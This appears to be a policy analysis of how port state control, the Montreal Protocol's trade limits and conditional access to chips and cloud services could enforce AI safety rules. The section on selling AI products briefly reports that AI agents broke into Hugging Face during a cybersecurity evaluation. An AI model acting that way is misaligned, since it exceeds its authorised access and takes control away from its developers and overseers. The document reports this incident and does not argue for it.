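Even a rule that is cheap to follow can fail if inspectors rarely catch violations. If they catch a violation on only one port call in fifty, the owner will ignore a rule that costs $150,000 to follow, even if every country has adopted it.

To enforce the $500,000 rule, port states need a heavier penalty than detention, such as refusal of access. Suppose the ship earns $4 million a year, spread evenly over its calls. A permanent ban from the ports that apply the rule would cost the owner *s* × $4 million a year, which exceeds $500,000 if those ports receive more than an eighth of the ship's calls. But this assumes that the ship earns nothing in place of the lost calls. If it could find other cargoes that paid 90% as much, the ban would cost less than $400,000 a year, and the owner would go back to breaking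 the rule.

Refusal of access is also hard to use against the largest registries because they are on the White List, which exempts their ships from bans for repeated detention. If Liberia rejected an expensive rule, Dutch inspectors could detain its ships but not ban them, unless there were enough detentions to move Liberia to the Grey List.

The model underestimates how well detention enforces equipment rules. It assumes that an owner can pay for a detention and carry on as before, but an owner who has left out a required device will usually have to buy it before the ship can sail, so leaving it out only postpones the expense. The result that no share is enough applies mainly to rules that an owner can break again after release, such as a limit on sulphur in fuel.

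It is too optimistic about inspections. The Paris MoU schedules them by the time since the last one, so extra calls within its region don't add much to the risk of being inspected. Even if inspectors found the violation every time, the owner of a low-risk ship, due for inspection only every three years, would expect to lose about $67,000 a year, less than the $150,000 cost of compliance. The first detention would probably end the ship's low-risk status, but until then the owner would save money by not complying.

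### How one port's decision affects the next

Liberia's objection saves the owner the cost of compliance, minus the expected cost of detentions. In the $150,000 example, the objection is worth $150,000 a year if no port applies the rule, $70,000 if a fifth of the ship's calls are in ports that do, and nothing if 37.5% are. As more port states adopt the rule, more ships comply and the objection attracts fewer owners to Liberia's register. It may put owners off, since a ship whose flag state issues no certificate has to carry some other proof that it complies. If it does, Liberia has a commercial reason to accept the rule.

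This feedback can stop before every ship complies. Suppose half of all port calls are in ports that apply the rule. The whole fleet complies if every ship makes half its calls there, but only half the fleet complies if half the ships make all their calls there and the rest make none. No penalty in those ports, however large, will affect ships that never call there. Tankers that carry sanctioned oil have separated themselves from the rest of the fleet in roughly this way.

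The economist Scott Barrett describes the same feedback among governments. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that some technical standards spread by themselves once enough countries have adopted them, because each adoption makes the next one cheaper. One of his examples is a ban on large container ships that don't run on hydrogen. The first country to impose it would have trouble, since few ports would sell the fuel. But as more countries joined, more ports would stock hydrogen and more owners would have suitable ships, until the remaining countries found it cheaper to join than to stay out. Barrett thinks network effects like these helped standards for oil tankers spread.

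A trade penalty can produce a tipping point even without network effects. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model a group of *N* identical countries that can each contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as a stable climate. Contributors put tariffs on countries that don't contribute, and those countries retaliate. Let *f* be what a country saves by not contributing, and *g* what it gains from free trade with one other country instead of a tariff war. A country that joins *k* members gains *g* from each of them, loses *g* from each of the *N* − 1 − *k* outsiders, and gives up *f*. Joining pays when

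*k* > (*N* − 1)/2 + *f*/(2*g*)

The tipping point is therefore always more than half of the other countries. If *f* is larger than *g* × (*N* − 1), joining isn't worthwhile even when every other country has joined, just as no share of ports is enough for the $500,000 rule.

Without retaliation the tipping point is lower, and even the first country may benefit from joining. In shipping, a small flag state has few ways to retaliate against Rotterdam, but the United States has many. Its threats against supporters of the Net-Zero Framework in 2025 made it riskier to be among the first to join.

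Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on German university students, who played for small sums in groups of five. Each group could keep trade and the public good separate or link them. In one version, trade was valuable enough that a player earned more by joining once three of the other four had joined. In another, trade was worth less, and joining earned a player more only if all four others had joined.

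When a single player could impose the link and nobody had to contribute, 19 of 20 groups tried it in the high-value version and 15 coordinated well. In the low-value version, all 20 tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Groups that failed rarely recovered. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran games in which the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it reached the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute. Under this rule, three quarters of the groups in the low-value version adopted the link and coordinated successfully, although they took longer to try it.

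The experiment supports the common practice of having treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. It is less informative about which states those should be, because its players were identical, while in shipping a decision by China or the Netherlands affects far more port calls than one by Tuvalu.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite MARPOL as a real case of tipping. Coastal states wanted to keep polluting tankers out for their own protection, so their threat to exclude them was credible. Such a threat is easier to believe when it protects a state from oil spills than when it enforces a rule that mostly benefits other countries. Barrett warns that more severe punishments tend to be less credible, and that harsh trade penalties may look illegitimate and provoke a trade war. A port that turns away an ore carrier also hurts the steelmaker waiting for the ore.

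### One large market instead of many ports

The "California effect" needs only one large market, whereas tipping requires many governments to act. The political scientist David Vogel described the effect in *Trading up* (1995), naming it after the state whose environmental standards often spread to other places. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a strict market has to meet that market's standard. Once it has paid to comply, it has less reason to oppose the same standard at home and may even support it, because the standard would burden local competitors that don't export.

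The market has to be big enough that companies would rather comply than lose access to it. Linnekin, writing about food rules, puts the loss from a Californian ban at 12% of a product's potential market and notes that some companies may have to ask whether the product is still viable. That is much less than the 37.5% in the shipping example. But a food that is illegal in California loses all its lawful sales there, while a ship that breaks a rule has only a one-in-ten chance of detention at each port call.

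Making one strict version for everyone must also cost less than making two. Brannon and Kemp (2021) report that when California passed a law on what makers of cleaning products must disclose, the industry prepared to follow it for all products sold in the United States. Separate labels and stock for one state would have been a nuisance. A company that can easily separate its customers will meet the standard only in California, just as a shipowner can burn clean fuel near Rotterdam and dirty fuel in mid-ocean.

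A hull, by contrast, cannot be swapped between ports. The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on tankers visiting the United States, and MARPOL later adopted its own double-hull requirements. Marine Link credits the American law with leading to the international one. The sequence fits the California effect, although governments also had their own reasons to want safer tankers after several large spills.

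How often the effect occurs is disputed, and Wikipedia's *California effect* (2018) describes the evidence as limited and confined to certain sectors. Even where it does occur, it changes what companies make but not necessarily what other governments require.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The best comparison outside shipping is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its article 4 restricts trade with states that haven't joined. The current text, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. The original export ban bound only parties that were developing countries.

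The parties also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. They considered also banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have covered anything from electronics to frozen food. They dropped the idea in 1993 because their technical experts had advised that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to detect, and impossible to detect in some electronics, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

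Two other paragraphs of article 4 resemble the shipping rules. Paragraph 9 treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical, much as MARPOL treats a state that declines an amendment. Paragraph 8 lets the parties exempt a non-party that can show it complies. The parties considered this exemption for Colombia, which appears in UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*. But under the Montreal Protocol the state must comply, while in shipping an individual owner can comply even if the flag state refuses. A Korean factory could not escape the trade limits by giving up CFCs on its own. Article 4 therefore put direct pressure on governments to join, whereas port state control lets a government stay out while its shipowners follow the rule.

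By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The 24 states outside it had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

South Korea is the clearest case of a country that the trade limits may have persuaded. Its own production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost far more than the aid on offer. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and many electronics makers used CFCs as solvents. It joined in 1992. The ban that most threatened those exports covered products made with CFCs, and the parties abandoned it a year after South Korea joined because they couldn't enforce it. If fear of that ban persuaded South Korea to join, it did so only because nobody yet knew that the ban was unenforceable.

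China and India are evidence against giving the trade limits too much credit. The limits were in the treaty from the start, yet few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. China and India made clear they would join only if they received enough money. Both had huge domestic markets and less to lose from exclusion than South Korea did. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It was to have $240 million for its first three years, including $80 million for China and India's accession. Membership then grew quickly.

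Barrett gives the trade threat more weight, calling it the main incentive to join and arguing that it worked so well the parties never had to carry it out. The economist Ulrich Wagner, whom Barrett and Dannenberg cite, found that because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries led others to join. The OECD thinks nobody can separate the effects of the trade limits from those of the fund, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and public alarm about the ozone hole. It suggests that the fund brought in China and India, and that their membership then left so little trade outside the treaty that almost every other country had to follow.

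The OECD's account fits the dates better than one that mainly credits the trade threat. In the shipping model's terms, the trade limits raised the cost of refusing, while the fund lowered the cost of complying. New technology also made complying cheaper. Many American industries replaced CFCs sooner or more cheaply than they had predicted, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes. DeSombre (2000) calls the case "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, which is a reason not to assume the same measures would work elsewhere.

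Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol was imperfect even though nearly every country had joined. In the mid-1990s, smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, including new CFCs labelled as recycled. Recycled CFCs were still legal to trade and chemically identical to new ones, so customs officers had to rely on paperwork to tell them apart.

### Conditions for conditional access to work

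The shipping model and these cases point to four conditions, which a later section applies to AI chips and cloud services.

- Access must be valuable and hard to replace. What counts is the difference between trading with the ports or markets that apply the rule and the next best alternative. South Korea's electronics exporters had no good substitute for American and European customers, while a sanctioned tanker can sell its cargo in India.
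- Most of those who control access must take part. They need not include every government, but a few large ports or producers that stay out can give the objectors somewhere to go. Participation matters even more if the objectors can retaliate.
- Officials must be able to check compliance when a ship or product enters. A missing ballast tank is visible in any port. The Montreal parties gave up on goods made with CFCs because the finished product often bore no trace of them.
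- The penalty must exceed the cost of compliance after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. If violators are caught one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what they save on each occasion. Governments can also narrow the gap by helping to pay for compliance, as the Montreal fund did.

Strength in one term of the model can only partly offset weakness in another. Heavier penalties can make up for patchy inspections, but governments may hesitate to impose them. The model also multiplies its terms, so a penalty of any size has no effect on a ship that never calls at a port where inspectors apply the rule.

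## What would take the place of the port in AI?

Suppose governments agreed to make developers test advanced AI models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but Canada rejected the rule. A Canadian developer could skip the tests without breaking Canadian law. But it would probably train its model on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. It might rent those chips in a Dutch data centre, and it would want customers in Germany. Any of these countries could make the tests a condition of doing business.

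The example is hypothetical because no treaty sets technical standards for AI models as MARPOL does for ships. Kushe and Mugdha (2025) note in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* that governments have not even agreed on what counts as a high-risk AI system. The comparison with shipping is therefore about how such a rule could work once it existed.

| In shipping | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main difference |
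|---|---|---|
| Ship | An AI model and the service through which customers use it | A developer can copy a model, change it overnight and offer it in many countries at once |
| Flag state | The country where the developer is based | The developer may train the model in a second country and run it in a third |
| Port | A chip sale, a rented data centre or a product market | Only the data centre puts the developer's work on the regulating country's territory |
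| Certificate | A licence from the home regulator, or test results | No internationally accepted form exists |
| Inspector | A regulator or an independent evaluator | Much of the work is testing behaviour rather than looking at equipment |
| Detention | Closing a cloud account or taking a model off the market | The developer can carry on elsewhere |
| Equal-treatment clause | None yet | The EU applies its own law to foreign developers, but no treaty obliges other governments to do the same |

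Detention has the weakest equivalent in AI. A ship held in Rotterdam can't earn money anywhere, but a developer barred from Germany can still serve customers in Canada and Brazil. The developer loses one market or one supplier, so the penalty is more like refusal of access.

### Selling chips

According to *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), computing power is the AI input that governments can control most easily, because officials can count, track and withhold chips. Few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them.

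Port inspectors can check a ship many times over its working life, but a chip usually crosses the border only once. Officials can then check how many chips the buyer is getting, who the buyer is and where the chips are going. They can't check the model, because the buyer hasn't trained it yet.

AI chips stay useful for only a few years, so sellers get some later chances to enforce the rule by refusing new orders from a developer who has broken it. But a developer who expects this can stock up in advance.

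Inspecting chips after they are sold raises a legal problem that port inspections don't. A Dutch inspector needs no permission from Liberia to board a Liberian ship in Rotterdam, but a foreign inspector would need Canada's permission to enter a data centre in Toronto. Even if the buyer agreed to inspections in the sales contract, Canada could keep the inspectors out. Chips that report how their owner uses them, or that the seller can switch off remotely, would avoid this problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

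### Renting computing power

Of the three points of control, cloud computing is most like a port. The chips stay in one place, and the customer connects to them to send data and instructions and receive results, often for weeks while a developer trains a large model. A data centre in the Netherlands is on Dutch territory, so Dutch officials could inspect it without another country's permission. They could also order the cloud company to close the customer's account at any time.

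The cloud company can see who the customer is, how many chips they rent and for how long, which gives a rough measure of the scale of training. Network traffic can also help show whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, because training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections between chips. None of this shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon, so an evaluator has to test the model itself to find out.

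The test also has to happen before the customer downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The customer can do this when training ends, and can then run the model in Canada. A developer could also split the work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large training run, a risk raised in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

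### Selling AI products

Most customers use a model over the internet, so only questions and answers cross the border. Regulators can test such a model at any time, and would need to test it repeatedly because the developer can change it. Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download and keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy.

A test can show what a model can do, but it shows much less about how the developer made the model. Port inspectors had the same difficulty with oil that tankers discharged at sea. To enforce rules about training data or the amount of compute, a regulator would depend heavily on the developer's own records.

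An inspection at the point of sale also can't prevent harm that happens before a product goes on sale, such as an accident during testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw the incident as an example of developers losing control of advanced systems.

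### The EU's rules for foreign developers

The European Union already requires AI developers to follow its rules in order to sell in its market. Its AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. All developers covered by these rules must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

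The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access is the closest equivalent now in force to detaining a ship.

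The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked one set of developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the office means to enforce the Act actively. By 24 November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A request for information is like asking to see a ship's papers. These are early steps, and developers do not yet know what would make the Commission block a model.

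The office's model evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Paris MoU inspectors, by comparison, carried out more than 16,000 inspections in 2025. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, which makes the gap less serious, but each evaluation takes far more specialised work than checking a lifeboat.

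Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and X has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, so it still has to obey the Act but must find its own way to prove that it does. An American ship without a statement of voluntary compliance is in a similar position in a foreign port.

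The United States has accepted no treaty that contains these duties, yet American developers must meet them to sell in Europe. In that respect the Act works much like port state control. Its legal basis is different, because the EU is enforcing a standard it wrote alone, like a port state that sets its own conditions of entry. That makes the Act easier for other governments to attack. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences.

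The EU has also delayed the Act's rules for AI in high-risk uses. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay did not include the duties on general-purpose models.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an international system that borrows openly from shipping and aviation. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. In one version of the standards, it would have to license:

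- the development and release of models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10²⁴ calculations;
- companies that train models above a set scale;
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

The thresholds would need frequent revision. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations each.

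Member countries would enforce the organization's certificates through their own trade laws, because the organization itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would allow in an AI product only if every country in its supply chain was certified. If Canada had no certificate, Germany would refuse the Canadian developer's model and any software a French company had built on it. Members could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

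An import ban this broad would be hard to enforce. It might cover a car part an engineer designed with the Canadian model's help. The part would show no trace of the AI, which is also why the Montreal Protocol's proposed ban on goods made with CFCs failed. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and mention digital marks and records that follow a product through each stage of production. Such records could identify a model built into a piece of software, but probably not one that an engineer consulted.

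Members would also be tempted to keep buying from uncertified countries, since each would bear the cost of its own ban while all shared the benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans part of the standard itself. A country that failed to enforce them would lose its certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. MARPOL similarly requires its parties to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties, but a port state that fails to do so doesn't lose access to other countries' ports.

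Fewer governments might agree to the stricter rule at the start. If a large market later left, the rest would have to cut off trade with it or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

Some writers present the IMO as a model because it audits its member states and because foreign ports can turn away or detain the ships of a state that falls short. But port inspectors also consider the condition of each ship, so a sound ship registered in such a state can still pass inspection and sail.

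The proposal is closer to another of its models, the American system of aviation safety ratings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. If the government fails, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The rating applies to the government, so even a careful airline can lose access if its government supervises poorly.

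There are good reasons to certify countries. A home regulator can watch a model during training, which a foreign regulator at the point of sale can't do. The home regulator can also keep technical secrets within the country, whereas international inspectors might carry them abroad. For countries that can't afford a specialized regulator, the international organization could monitor companies on request.

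Trager and colleagues argue that similar systems have succeeded elsewhere, but their evidence is thin. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, though better aircraft must explain much of that. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with them rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that countries changed their rules under pressure, but not that criminals laundered less money.

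### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think so. Their appendix assumes that trade law covers AI, which lawyers still debate, and relies on three sets of rules:

- The WTO's agreements on goods and services both contain the exception for protecting life and health that might cover port measures.
- The same agreements have exceptions for essential security interests.
- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows safety requirements for products and favours those based on international standards, which the new organization could supply.

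Under the first exception, a restriction may also have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it and how much it limits trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect controls based on agreed standards to pass if they reduce the risk.

The question about alternatives is harder for their proposal than they suggest. If the Canadian developer had run every required test and Germany still refused its model because Canada had no certificate, Canada could argue that Germany should have looked at the test results. The United States lost on a similar point in the shrimp dispute, when the WTO's Appellate Body criticised it for blocking shrimp caught with turtle-safe methods merely because the shrimp came from uncertified countries. A system that tests each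 model would be easier to defend.

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, is more sceptical of AI trade restrictions in general. She argues that limits on chip exports and similar policies could violate the principle of non-discrimination, and that they mostly help countries that already have the largest technology companies. Her examples are policies that governments adopted largely for their own advantage, whereas Trager and colleagues have an agreed safety standard in mind. But a chip ban could easily serve both purposes, and a WTO panel would have to decide how much weight to give the safety reason.

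Security exceptions may not avoid the problem. They refer to what a government itself considers necessary, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether the conditions for using the exception existed.

Governments could also write AI rules into new trade agreements. According to Kushe and Mugdha, only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit provision on AI in October 2025, and most of those provisions were aspirational. Kushe and Mugdha suggest clauses that guarantee non-discriminatory access to computing power and advance notice of new chip controls. A country that signed such a clause would find it harder to deny chips to a partner that rejected an AI safety rule, unless the clause made an exception for safety.

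### Denying chips to countries that stay out

Several proposals rely on chips rather than on the product market. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the strictest. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require international monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

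Article VI covers chip sales. A new international agency would track every transfer and normally approve sales between parties, but sales to non-parties would face a "presumption of denial". This leaves room for exceptions, but the intention is clear from the draft's first article, under which only parties may own chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Transfers of chipmaking machines would be more tightly limited, even between parties, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

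The authors' notes on If Anyone Builds It would still let people in non-party countries rent chips in a party's data centre, where the agency would check that they weren't breaking the limits on training. This is closer to the maritime method, since the Canadian developer could use the chips under supervision even though Canada had refused to join. The notes add that parties could close this route too, by banning non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

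Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept the chip article in a revised draft of November 2025 but changed who would be in charge. The first draft gave decisions to a council of 15 countries. The revision starts with a council of just the United States and China. They could veto changes to the technical rules, while other members would have no obvious way to decline a change except to leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. A MARPOL party, by contrast, can reject a single amendment and remain in the treaty.

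The drafters cite as precedents the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western countries limited technology exports to the Communist bloc. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents it as a proposal and suggests that the two governments begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home and telling each other about major training runs.

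*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a milder version for the United States and its allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with poorer countries, and work together to stop non-members from undermining these efforts, partly by limiting exports of chips and cloud computing. Most countries willing to accept all three commitments could join, and a member that broke them could be expelled and cut off. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a related "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on existing export controls.

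Sharing benefits would serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's fund. O'Keefe warns that it could backfire if a country took the chips and models and then broke its promises. He also accepts that the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect, because AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Denying a country these chips therefore hurts its hospitals and universities as well as any dangerous project.

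These proposals differ in how much evasion they can tolerate. Port state control can be useful even if some ships avoid strict ports, since one ship burning dirty fuel does limited damage. If the MIRI draft treaty is right about superintelligence, a single successful project outside the treaty could be a catastrophe. The draft therefore goes beyond trade measures and permits parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities in countries that never joined.

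### Excluding a country or testing each model

A Cameroonian ship that meets Annex VI can trade in Rotterdam even though Cameroon never joined the annex. Similarly, the EU AI Act allows a Canadian model onto the EU market if the model meets the Act's requirements. Trager and colleagues would keep the model out until Canada was certified, and the draft treaty would normally refuse chips to its developer, however careful the developer was.

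Excluding a whole country puts more pressure on its government, because even exporters who comply lose sales and so have a reason to lobby for joining. South Korea, for example, may have joined the Montreal Protocol on CFCs because it feared for its electronics exports. But exclusion also weakens each developer's reason to comply. If the Canadian company can't sell in Germany whatever it does, running the tests only adds to its costs.

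Exclusion is also hard to threaten convincingly against a country that others depend on. Suppose the country that rejected the rule were not Canada but the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Germany would have to give up many of the best AI products to punish it, and American officials would know that German companies were very reluctant to do that. Germany would lose much less by refusing one American model that had failed a test, since its companies could switch to a model that had passed.

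Testing each model gives regulators little information about how its developer behaved during training. A workable system might accept certificates from countries with competent regulators and test models from everywhere else.

### What an equal-treatment clause for AI would say

There appears to be no published proposal to create port state control for AI under that name. An AI treaty could nevertheless borrow MARPOL's equal-treatment clause and its rule on rejected amendments. In plain words, the result might read:

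1. Each member applies the treaty's requirements to every model that a developer offers to customers in its territory or trains in its data centres, so that developers from countries outside the treaty get no better treatment than those from member countries.
2. A country that rejects an amendment counts as outside the treaty for that amendment only.
3. A developer whose country issues no certificate may prove compliance in another way, such as through tests by an approved evaluator.
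4. No member may turn away a model that meets the requirements because of where it comes from.

Under these terms, the Canadian developer could pay an evaluator to run the tests and then sell in Germany, even if Canada stayed outside the agreement. The fourth sentence goes further than MARPOL's article 5(4), which forbids treating outsiders' ships better than members' ships but doesn't forbid treating them worse. A country in Panama's position could cite this specific rule if another government used AI inspections to punish that country's companies over an unrelated dispute.

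The clause would not cover a model that a developer trained in its home country and used only inside its own company. A further sentence would have to cover chip sales, allowing a buyer in a country outside the treaty to have chips if it registered them and accepted inspections. Canada could block this by refusing to admit the inspectors.

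## Would conditional access to chips and cloud services blunt an opt-out from AI rules?

Denying a country chips and cloud services can slow its AI developers, but there is little evidence that it would make a major power accept a rule it had rejected. Most of the evidence comes from American export controls, which serve national security and don't enforce any international agreement. A Cameroonian ship can trade in Rotterdam if it meets Annex VI, but a Chinese developer can't earn the right to buy the best American chips by running safety tests. The controls therefore show the effects of losing access more often than how governments respond when access comes with conditions.

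### What the United States has asked for in return for chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it claims authority over many chips that never enter American territory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) explains that if a factory in Taiwan uses American design software and machinery, the US government says it can forbid the sale of the resulting chips. A foreign company that defies the rule can lose all its American suppliers and customers, so companies comply even if their own governments haven't agreed to it.

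The Biden administration came closest to conditional access for whole countries with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Canada, could buy chips without a licence.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could normally buy none.
- Every other country could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. Its government could double the cap by agreeing to align its own export controls with American security standards.

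The rule made some allowance for ordinary business. A single buyer could get chips with the computing power of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year under a general exemption, according to figures in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could get one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

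The offer of a doubled cap would have been a good test of whether governments change their laws to get chips, but the Trump administration announced shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Industry and several American partners had protested against the rule.

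The new administration preferred individual deals. The United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. So a wealthy government changed its policy to get chips, although the United States wanted investment and the exclusion of a Chinese competitor as well as security.

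A draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have extended this approach to the whole world. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced relatively light conditions, and larger buyers would have needed government approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the rule would have required security assurances from the buyer's government and a "matching investment" in American AI from the buyer. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March. Three days later it opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of American companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and security.

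The United States also offered China some chips on conditions. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of Nvidia's H200, an older and weaker chip than the GB300, case by case. The seller must stay under a volume cap, check who the customers are and have an independent laboratory test the chips, which carry a 25% tariff. But China's government discourages purchases of American AI chips to help its own chipmakers, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This is like a flag state responding to Rotterdam's inspections by telling its ships to trade elsewhere. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

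### The rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the ban by renting American chips in another country's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. By comparison, the American developer xAI has more than 220,000 chips in its first large data centre.

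The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, and those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get it. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless they belong to an American company. American officials will consider how effective each country's own export controls are, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This partly keeps the Diffusion Rule's bargain, but without a fixed reward. The Commerce Department may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

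The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the customer receives no chips, software or technology. It had also asked Congress for a law on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the department appears to be claiming broader authority through the rule.

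Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. It normally releases a major model every six months. An unnamed person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, and that Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

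These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and the rule isn't the only cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, harder for other developers. Partly for this reason, another Chinese company, Z.AI, was already behind with its GLM-5.5 model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation mainly affect updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips affect the long training runs behind new flagships. The release date of Kimi K4 should therefore be better evidence of the rule's effect than the delay to GLM-5.5.

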